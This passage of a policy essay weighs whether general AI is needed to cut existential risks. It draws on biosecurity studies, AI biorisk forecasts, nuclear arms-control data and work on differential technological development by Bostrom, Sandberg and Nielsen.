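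The most striking result is also the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two Danish homes that had far-ultraviolet lamps with ten that didn't. After adjusting for age, the home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 per cent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31 per cent fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance. If the lamps explained the reductions, the home with lamps in more rooms should have done at least as well as the other.

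The researchers did not assign the Danish homes at random, and the home that did best also cleaned its common rooms more often than most. They counted urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria and would not be affected by cleaner air. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

A French trial should provide better evidence. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices to decrease the incidence* describes 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. Every device looked switched on, but hidden filters blocked the light in half the homes. The two groups of homes then swapped conditions for a second winter, which ended in April 2026.

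Even a small effect from cleaner air could matter in a pandemic, depending on how contagious the virus is. If each infected person passes it to 1.1 others on average, cutting transmission by 10 per cent lowers that to 0.99, and the outbreak shrinks. If each person infects three others, the same cut leaves 2.7, and the outbreak keeps growing quickly. Cleaner air alone would then have to prevent more than two-thirds of transmission to stop the outbreak, and no trial has reliably shown an effect of that size.

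Stronger light might prevent more illness. The Danish lamps kept to an exposure limit about a twentieth of what an American safety body allows for skin, and Esvelt thinks even higher doses may prove safe. Researchers need to find out how much light people can tolerate and how much illness it prevents in ordinary buildings. General AI could help plan those studies, but people would still have to install the lamps and count infections.

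### Screening DNA orders, and how much AI helps attackers

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen each order by checking it for dangerous sequences and making sure the customer has a good reason to want them. Esvelt estimated that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. In 2022, members of an industry group screened orders voluntarily, but some other companies presumably did not. Checking a sequence against a list of dangerous ones needs only ordinary software, and a narrow AI tool might recognise dangerous sequences missing from the list. Making every company take part would require a law.

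The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives some idea of how much screening might help. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their estimates would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, gained certain abilities. The table shows the experts' median answers.

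| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. The forecasters considered screening together with measures to stop people misusing AI models, so the study doesn't show how much screening alone would achieve. The estimate also assumes that companies keep the inner workings of their most capable models private. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't enforce its safeguards afterwards.

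These figures can't go directly into the earlier comparison of existential risks, because they include epidemics far too small to be existential. AI itself would cause the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, so the rise is no reason to build AI unless others will build it anyway.

Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' reasoning was right, a roughly fivefold rise in risk may have come earlier than they expected.

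But a high score on a virology test doesn't mean a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in summer 2025 working on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half had access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

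Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and usually got further before getting stuck. Hong and colleagues later combined all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could have ranged from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

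The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but it doesn't show that later models can't. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the main comparison could have missed a substantial benefit. The trial also didn't test trained biologists. Esvelt worries more about them than about beginners because they already have the practical skills.

The result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 of them to predict it. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed, and virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. After learning the result, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise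 it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult virology test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Anyone who uses test scores to predict how much AI will help pandemic defence could also overestimate it.

### Designing a countermeasure within days

The best argument for general AI is that it might stop a virus that gets past the other defences. Scientists still have no effective HIV vaccine after decades of work, and an attacker might deliberately make a virus that resists existing vaccines and drugs. An AI that understood biology, medicine and manufacturing better than any research team might design a countermeasure and a backup within days. It might also plan the trials and work out which factories could make the doses.

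Protecting people even a few days sooner can save many lives. If infections double every three days and protection reaches people ten days sooner, about a tenth as many will have caught the virus by the time it arrives.

Vaccine design is already fast for many viruses. Esvelt notes that scientists can design an effective vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. Most of the delay comes from testing the vaccine, getting it approved, and making and distributing enough doses. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the genome. Governments have since aimed to have a vaccine within 100 days, so an AI that designed one instantly would save about one of those days.

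Even 100 days may be too long to wait for a vaccine. The omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. General AI might shorten some of the later stages of vaccine development, for example by predicting side effects. But giving a new vaccine to billions of people without first testing it on some people would be very risky. Governments can already save time by building spare factories and preparing trials that could start as soon as an outbreak does.

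Earlier detection might save more time than faster design. Suppose health officials would normally notice a virus once it had infected 1 per cent of travellers, but airport swabs reveal it at 0.015 per cent. That is about six doublings earlier, or 18 days if infections double every three days.

Narrow biological models could do much of the design work that remains, such as proposing molecules that might stick to a virus's proteins. General models were not obviously better at this work in 2025. Hong and colleagues found that general models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though newer models may make fewer mistakes.

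Narrow models help less with deciding which designs to pursue or combining evidence from several fields. Scientists do both now, and a general AI that only gave advice could help them. Letting it act without them would add little as long as trials and factories limit how fast the work can go.

The case for general AI is strongest where nobody knows how to design a countermeasure, as with HIV. Even then, a government could protect people with respirators and early warning while scientists looked for one. Esvelt thinks these defences together could make civilisation "virtually immune" to the catastrophic misuse of biology. That seems too optimistic while sequencing covers few sites and trials of cleaner air remain inconclusive.

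Even if all these measures failed, general AI would be hard to justify for pandemic defence alone. On Ord's estimates, building human-level AI would add about six times as much existential risk as it could remove by preventing every engineered pandemic. To justify building it, a developer would also have to count the protection it could offer against other dangers.

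## Whether lowering the risk of nuclear war needs advanced AI

Governments could end the danger of nuclear war by dismantling about 12,000 warheads, and they already know how. But they have kept nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, and some people argue that general AI is the most promising way to end the danger. Their argument has four steps.

1. Every year carries some risk of nuclear war, and the risk accumulates.
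2. Political progress can lower the risk, but it has proved reversible.
3. A superhuman AI could govern countries, or mediate between them, better than people can.
4. Anyone who wants to stop AI therefore owes the world another way out.

### A risk that builds up

The first step is to treat nuclear war as a state risk, meaning that even a low yearly risk adds up for as long as the weapons exist. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* takes the same view.

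Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, but a large survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a rough idea of what specialists believe. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely it was that, before 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

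If the yearly risk stayed constant, the experts' figure would imply about a 22 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over a century and about 92 per cent over a thousand years. But the risk can change. If governments halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total chance would stay below 5 per cent however long humanity lasted.

That would take steady progress, and the argument's second step is that politics doesn't provide it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and weeks later some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. After the Cold War, arsenals shrank, trade grew and China's leaders shared power. But since the mid-2010s Xi Jinping has concentrated power, Russia has invaded Ukraine and North Korea has enlarged its arsenal.

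Political progress lowered the risk of nuclear war for a couple of decades without AI. That progress can be lost, but even a temporary reduction in risk counts when judging whether politics is an alternative to advanced AI.

The fourth step requires too much of AI's critics. Under the necessity condition, they need only offer an alternative good enough that AI's extra protection no longer justifies its extra danger, even if the alternative doesn't end nuclear danger completely. People who make the argument also suggest other technologies, such as missile shields and synthetic food for a nuclear winter, so even they don't treat general AI as the only thing that could help.

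Some also argue that nuclear war is a greater danger than AI because astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. If AIs often destroyed the civilisations that built them, some of those AIs should have spread across the galaxy, where astronomers might see them. A civilisation that died in a nuclear war would leave no such trace. But civilisations that built AI safely should have spread too, and astronomers don't see them either. The absence of both may mean that intelligent life is rare.

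### Ten more years of nuclear risk

Someone can accept that nuclear risk accumulates and still argue that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, so another decade of nuclear risk would be worth accepting for another decade of safety research before building advanced AI.

Ord's estimates support the reply. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent a century, or roughly 0.01 percentage points per decade. His estimate for human-level AI, if someone builds it, is 20 per cent. If nuclear war were the only danger in waiting, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the AI risk from 20 to 19.98 per cent. Even if he has underestimated the nuclear risk by a factor of 100, safety research would only have to lower the AI risk to a little under 19 per cent.

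Ten years of research might achieve less than that, and other dangers would build up in the meantime. But for someone who thinks AI could easily go wrong, the risk of nuclear war alone is little reason to hurry.

The reply would be weaker if AI were the only thing that could sharply reduce the risk of nuclear war. AI could most plausibly help by checking compliance with treaties, advising leaders in a crisis, detecting attacks and shooting down missiles.

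### Checking treaties

Narrow tools are well suited to much of the work of checking whether a country is obeying a treaty. Software can compare satellite photographs and flag a new silo or a missile launcher that has moved, and an analyst can check its findings against the same photographs.

The harder problem is getting access, because a satellite can't count the warheads inside a closed missile or a storage bunker. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases and required both to exchange data about their weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated) reports that both countries stopped exchanging the public version of that data in 2023. General AI might draw better inferences from the evidence that remained, but a government accused of cheating could dismiss an inference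 that nobody else could check. Both sides could examine a simpler tool and agree in advance on what would count as a violation.

Better surveillance could also make war more likely. If a country could find all its rival's mobile missiles and submarines, it might be tempted to destroy them in a surprise attack, and the rival might fire first for fear of losing them. Williams and colleagues asked participants how the risk would change if missile submarines became easier to detect. The median participant expected no change, so this danger may be smaller than it sounds. But participants disagreed about whether the risk would rise or fall.

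### Advice and mediation in a crisis

People who want AI to govern or mediate argue that it would belong to no nation and could predict the effects of a policy better than any diplomat. They also expect countries that followed its advice to gain a decisive advantage over the rest. This last claim weakens their argument, because a government that expected its rival to gain that advantage would have a reason to attack before the AI was ready.

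An AI mediator might not look neutral. If an American company built it, China could not easily check whether the mediator's proposals favoured the United States, and Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese system. Even an AI without national loyalties can have goals that suit nobody. Mediation demands more trust than any other use, because both sides would have to rely on the same system while suspecting each other of planning an attack.

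Less ambitious uses would need less trust. Narrow tools could translate messages between leaders, and a general AI without autonomy could warn a president's staff that a rival might misread a planned troop movement. Each government could use its own system, so none would need to trust a rival's.

Even an AI adviser could do harm. If it overestimated the chance of an enemy attack, it might persuade a frightened leader to strike first, and officials with only minutes to decide could not examine its reasoning. If both sides had such advisers, each side might mistake the other's precautions for preparations for war. An adviser that helped leaders slow down would be safer than one that helped them act faster, and slowing down doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

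### Early warning and nuclear command

Early warning is a more limited task. Satellites look for the heat of a launch, radars track objects in flight, and software estimates whether the signals come from missiles. In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing, president of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes that leaders would have only a few minutes to respond to a warning that might be false. A narrow tool could compare signals from different sensors and help rule out false alarms.

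An AI system could not safely replace the people who check warnings of a nuclear attack. Suppose a system checks its data once a minute and mistakes harmless signals for an attack once in a million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is 0.25 per cent a year, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. Reducing the false alarms a hundredfold would still leave about two for each real attack.

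General AI would have the same problem, because real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false at almost any error rate. Developers also can't test either kind of system on a real attack by hundreds of missiles, since there has never been one. In 1983 the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning partly because it showed only a few missiles. His judgement drew on knowledge of how a war might start, which could be an argument for a more general system, but is also an argument for keeping a person with that knowledge on duty to assess warnings.

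A government can use a warning system that its rival doesn't trust, but its own leaders have to know when the system might be wrong. If it gave correct warnings in a thousand exercises, officers might stop questioning it. An attacker might also feed it false data. The greatest danger would be connecting it to the missiles, because an error could then launch them before anyone noticed.

Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how close they are to doing anything like this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) found that it was becoming much easier to add AI to nuclear command and communications, and called for AI safety researchers to join efforts to build trust between states. In its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the extent of AI's use in these systems as a growing uncertainty.

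Uncertainty about whether a country has automated nuclear launch is itself dangerous, because its rivals may put their own forces on higher alert if they believe it has, even if they are wrong.

In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were negotiating restrictions on AI in nuclear arsenals before a summit in Shenzhen. But the joint declaration that followed contained no commitment on AI. Its four points, listed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*, concerned nuclear dialogue, the United Nations, energy supplies and international courts.

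Limits on AI might reduce nuclear risk more than AI would. Williams and colleagues asked about a policy under which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. No participant in the analysed sample thought it would raise the risk. A defender of general AI therefore has to subtract the nuclear danger AI adds from the danger it removes.

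### Missile defence

Cheaper rockets and better guidance might one day make it possible to defend against a large nuclear attack. The AI in such a defense would only need to track incoming objects, separate warheads from decoys and direct interceptors, which narrow tools could do. They would have to act faster than people can, but their task would be as limited as an aircraft autopilot's. A country would still have to build and pay for the interceptors.

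A very good missile defense could still let through many warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 long-range warheads deployed. If it launched them all, a defense that stopped nine in ten would let through about 180.

The same shield would work much better for a country that attacked first. If its surprise attack left Russia with only 100 warheads, about ten would get through a shield that stops nine in ten. Russia would therefore have to trust that a shield built for protection would never be used to support a first strike. It might respond by keeping more missiles ready to launch or by building more. To get as many warheads through as it could without the shield, it would need to launch ten times as many.

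Washington and Moscow limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty partly for this reason, but the United States withdrew in 2002. General AI that made missile defences more effective would strengthen the incentive to attack first unless both sides were protected at the same time. That would require an agreement between them, so even this technical solution depends on arms control.

### What arms control has achieved

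Governments have cut the world's nuclear arsenals without advanced AI. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the total fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, a reduction of 83 per cent.

Treaties explain only part of the reduction in warheads. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of it happened in the 1990s, although officials often attribute it to current or recent agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty in 1991, which required large cuts in long-range weapons. Later that year, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Better relations made both kinds of reduction possible, and it is hard to say how many warheads the two countries would have eliminated without treaties.

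Having fewer warheads would make a nuclear war smaller, but not necessarily less likely. Hotlines are meant to reduce the chance of war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged US ship. Nobody can know whether the two sides would have clashed without that message, but sending it took almost no effort.

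Keeping weapons at lower readiness gives leaders more time to discover a mistake. Bush took American bombers off constant alert in 1991, but about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are still ready for use at short notice. Rohlfing argues that this readiness increases the risk of accidental war. She writes that governments resist reducing it because they believe a credible threat of retaliation prevents attacks.

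Governments also seem to be losing some of the gains. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the number of warheads available for military use at 9,745, up from a low of 9,272 in 2017. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. SIPRI expects the number of new warheads each year to soon exceed the number dismantled.

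### Since New START expired

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, though it counted some weapons on bombers differently. Since it expired on 5 February 2026, neither country has had a legal limit on its nuclear arsenal, for the first time in decades.

Russia had offered the previous September to keep to the main limits for another year, without inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently didn't reply to it before the treaty expired. He then called for a better treaty, and Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his administration wanted China to join the talks. Cuts at the American agencies responsible for arms control have also left fewer resources to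 negotiate and carry out a new agreement.

Accepting the Russian offer would have helped a little. Sokov, an analyst quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, said such an arrangement would be largely symbolic without inspections but could make the next few years slightly more predictable. Predictability matters because a government that can't tell what its rival is building may prepare for the worst. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that both countries seem ready to deploy more weapons.

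The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms-control talks and gave no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

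The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held formal discussions on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. In its December assessment, the association found that negotiations on new limits had still not begun. It proposed that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a replacement for New START.

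China has its own reasons to resist three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia. It has about 620 warheads, while they each have more than 5,000. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an International Crisis Group analyst as saying that China had avoided committing to such negotiations, which it considers unfair. A superhuman AI might propose better terms, but the dispute is over how many weapons each country should be allowed, and none of the three governments would have to accept the AI's proposal.

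### What six policies might achieve

Williams and colleagues asked participants to judge six policies that don't depend on advanced AI. Participants had to count only what a policy would itself cause. For example, they were not supposed to lower their forecast because a new treaty would be a sign that relations had already improved.

The table gives the median answers as percentages. The last two columns show the chance that governments would adopt each policy on a schedule consistent with a decision within three years.

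| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of how it might launch by mistake | 20 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
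| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by every nuclear-armed state | 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| A treaty to stop making nuclear material for weapons | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All six together | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Adopting all six would lower the median expert's forecast for 2045 from 5 to about 2.5 per cent. Six independent cuts of the sizes the experts gave would reduce the risk by about 65 per cent rather than about half, so they seem to have expected some overlap between the policies.

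The expected benefit is much smaller because governments may not adopt the policies. Multiplying each policy's risk reduction by its current chance of adoption and adding the results gives a reduction of about 13 per cent on the experts' figures and 3 per cent on the superforecasters', though these are rough calculations from medians. Participants thought that giving a non-profit $500 million to promote a policy would make its adoption more likely. For the crisis network, the experts' estimate rose from 15 to 25 per cent.

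A successor to New START was not among the six, but the 25 experts who assessed one thought it had a 20 per cent chance of adoption and would cut the risk by 20 per cent. The median participant thought summits between hostile countries would make no difference, which is a reason not to expect much from the Shenzhen meeting.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. Most participants were based in the United States or western Europe. About as many of the experts came from South Asia as from the United States, but very few came from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. Experts with more experience expected less from the policies. The researchers also acknowledge that their list favoured restraint, although some specialists believe stronger arsenals make war less likely.

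The survey also concerned wars that kill at least 10 million people, and humanity would survive most of these. A policy that halves the risk of such a war might reduce the risk of extinction by more or less than half. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate whether the policies are good value for money, partly because much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war probably comes from preventing the very largest wars.

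### What arms control can and cannot remove

Arms control can reduce both the chance of a nuclear war and its size. By Ord's figures, about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe. If crisis communication and lower alert levels halved the chance of war, and deep cuts to arsenals halved the chance that a war would be such a catastrophe, the existential risk from nuclear war would fall by three-quarters, from 0.1 to 0.025 per cent.

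Those reductions are invented, and some causes of war would be easier to remove than others. Hotlines and reviews are most useful against mistakes. Rohlfing considers mistakes, accidents and false warnings as likely to cause nuclear use as a deliberate decision. The experts in the survey nearly agreed. They gave a 1.3 per cent chance that a country would launch before 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate launch. The superforecasters put the chances at 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. If the superforecasters are right, most of the danger comes from deliberate launches, and better communication will help less.

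Arms control can't remove the possibility of a deliberate nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. Even after complete disarmament, people would still know how to make them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, which it could use to rebuild part of its arsenal. Rohlfing proposes strict international control of nuclear technology, backed by a legal ban on the weapons. She thinks people now know enough about monitoring to make this possible, but governments would have to enforce it for as long as the knowledge and materials existed.

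General AI would not remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. It might help governments enforce a ban, but only if they agreed to one. An AI powerful enough to disarm nuclear states against their will could impose almost anything else on them, and those states would have a strong reason to use their weapons before it could act.

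## Building protective technology first, and the problem of unknown risks

A vaccine or an arms treaty deals with one danger. Governments could also influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that people have protection before they need it. Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to change how fast it arrived. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

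### The order in which technologies arrive

The idea is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version in ancient China, where the followers of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities impractical. In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote *Differential technology development* to explain the idea to researchers and policymakers outside the small community that had discussed it. Sandberg, who worked on that paper, gives its principle as "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing".

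He describes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another one. The table applies them to coal power.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | A coal-fired power station |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Equipment that captures the station's carbon dioxide |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | A sea wall |
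| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | A wind farm |

Safety and defensive technologies are both protective. If general AI is the risky technology, methods for making it behave as intended are safety technology, and narrow AI tools are substitutes for it.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach called d/acc, or defensive acceleration. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, rather than all technology. The "d" also stands for "decentralised", because he didn't want protection to depend on a powerful central authority. An air filter a family can own fits this approach much better than mass surveillance, which Bostrom's 2002 paper listed among technologies worth pursuing vigorously.

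Timing can matter even if every technology arrives eventually. Suppose a dangerous technology will appear in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and that each unprotected year carries a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. The five-year gap adds about 2.5 per cent of risk. If governments speed up the defence by three years and delay the danger by two, the gap disappears. Sandberg gives the historical example of long sea voyages, which did not have to come before vaccines. The opposite order could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

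An imperfect ban can be useful if it delays a dangerous technology until the defence is ready, because only the order in which they arrive matters. Sandberg reviews bans on technologies ranging from margarine to blinding lasers and finds that none was completely effective. They worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Bans are less reassuring if a single violation could end civilisation, which was Bostrom's worry about self-replicating machines.

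### Bostrom's case for superintelligence first

Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue for early superintelligence, first in 2002 and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology arrives before superintelligence, humanity has to survive it without superintelligence's help and then survive the launch of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people survive whatever follows. The other technologies mostly wouldn't help with superintelligence in return. The main exception Bostrom allowed was that nanotechnology could help people reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, if that turned out to be the better route.

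Some invented figures show why this argument is serious and what it depends on. Suppose biotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence 10 per cent, and that a successful superintelligence would remove nine-tenths of the biotechnology risk.

| Order | Biotechnology risk | Superintelligence risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
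| Biotechnology first | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Biotechnology first, with safety research meanwhile | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |

Putting superintelligence first is clearly better if both risks are fixed, but putting it second gives researchers longer to make it safe. In this example, biotechnology should come first if the extra time would cut the risk from superintelligence below about 5.7 per cent. If defences such as respirators had already halved the risk from biotechnology, that threshold would rise to about 7.9 per cent. Every improvement in ordinary protection therefore weakens the case for putting superintelligence first.

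The argument also assumes, as Bostrom did in 2002, that people will eventually build superintelligence. If they never built it, the total risk in the example would be 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with the defences.

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's preferred order doesn't have to favor speeding up AI. Governments could instead slow the most dangerous biotechnology so that superintelligence arrives first. Esvelt's proposed limits on virus research would partly do this anyway.

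### Dangers nobody has foreseen

The alternatives examined so far, such as vaccines, arms control and asteroid tracking, all face the objection that they deal only with dangers people have already identified. The next danger might be one nobody has imagined, and a general AI could work on that too. If so, no list of separate measures could fully replace it.

Experts sometimes miss dangers. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because a form of lithium they had thought would do nothing contributed to the blast. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Bostrom's 2002 paper allowed for surprises by listing "something unforeseen" under each of its four types of existential disaster.

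Unforeseen dangers also make up a large part of some risk estimates. Ord gives 5.3 per cent to unforeseen and less-discussed dangers. Suppose other measures removed every non-AI risk in his table except these. If general AI then removed nine-tenths of that 5.3 per cent, it would lower the total risk only if its own risk was below about 4.8 per cent. Ord's estimate for human-level AI is far higher, at 20 per cent, so on his figures the objection doesn't save the case for AI. It could do so for someone who thinks AI is much safer than Ord does.

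Powerful AI may also increase the number of unforeseen dangers. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up science and so reveal threats that nobody suspects, while defending against them would often require changes to laws, buildings and habits across a whole society. Suppose scientists discover one civilisation-threatening technique per century and people need ten years to prepare for each. Society is then unprepared for a tenth of the time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but preparation still takes ten years, society is never prepared. To keep the unprepared time at a tenth, AI would have to make preparation ten times faster too.

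This is a reason for caution about premise 2, not a prediction. A superintelligence might recognise a dangerous line of research early and persuade people to avoid it. People have sometimes done this themselves. Nielsen's earlier writing describes scientists who abandoned work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, after concluding that immune systems might not recognise them.

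Some protection works even if no one knows the cause of the disaster. A smoke alarm responds to a fire from a type of battery that didn't exist when the alarm was installed. Stored food helps after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an unexplained crop failure, and respirators block viruses that no one has seen before. Independent review of risky physics experiments, which Bostrom recommended, could identify a danger before an experiment triggers it. He also counted peace, international cooperation and stable democracy as useful in almost every scenario, since countries that trust each other can respond to a surprise more quickly.

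These broad measures have limits. Food stores wouldn't help against a machine that copied itself until it had consumed the biosphere. Nielsen suggests self-sufficient colonies in space as insurance against some disasters on Earth, but he accepts that critics seem right to call them impractical for the next ten years, and perhaps the next fifty.

General AI therefore keeps some advantage against dangers that are both sudden and unaffected by broad protection. But part of that advantage comes from noticing a danger and explaining it to people, which an AI that only gave advice could also do. A defender of general, autonomous AI has to argue that the remaining advantage is worth the extra risk. That advantage is hard to estimate because it depends on dangers that nobody can describe. The same uncertainty applies to the new dangers AI might create.

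### Whether protection only buys time

Some people who prioritize making superintelligence safe object that defensive technology only postpones disaster, because filters wear out and attackers learn to get around screening. They think a superintelligence that reliably did what people intended could protect humanity permanently.

Most safety is temporary. Doctors give new flu vaccines every year because the virus changes, and nobody calls the vaccines a failure for needing an update. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that a civilisation has to keep solving the problem of safety for as long as it lasts. He writes that even if AIs replaced people, those AIs would have to worry about more powerful successors.

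Superintelligence could escape this cycle only if it could stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, which would take enormous and lasting power over everyone. A repressive world government that nobody could remove would itself be an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom warned in a 2002 paper that a small group could form one by controlling the first superintelligence. A free and permanently safe world might still be possible. But the more permanent the protection is meant to be, the worse it would be to get the system's goals wrong, whereas temporary defences leave people able to correct their mistakes.

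### Nielsen's case against treating alignment as the goal

AI developers usually describe the central safety problem as aligning AI with what people intend. Nielsen argues in his 2025 essay *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* that alignment is only part of what safety requires. His main concern is the destructive power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would make available, whether people or the machines themselves used it.

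He argues that a deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics, for instance, contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Training one superintelligence to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't limit another controlled by an army, and a criminal might remove the limits from a copy of the first.

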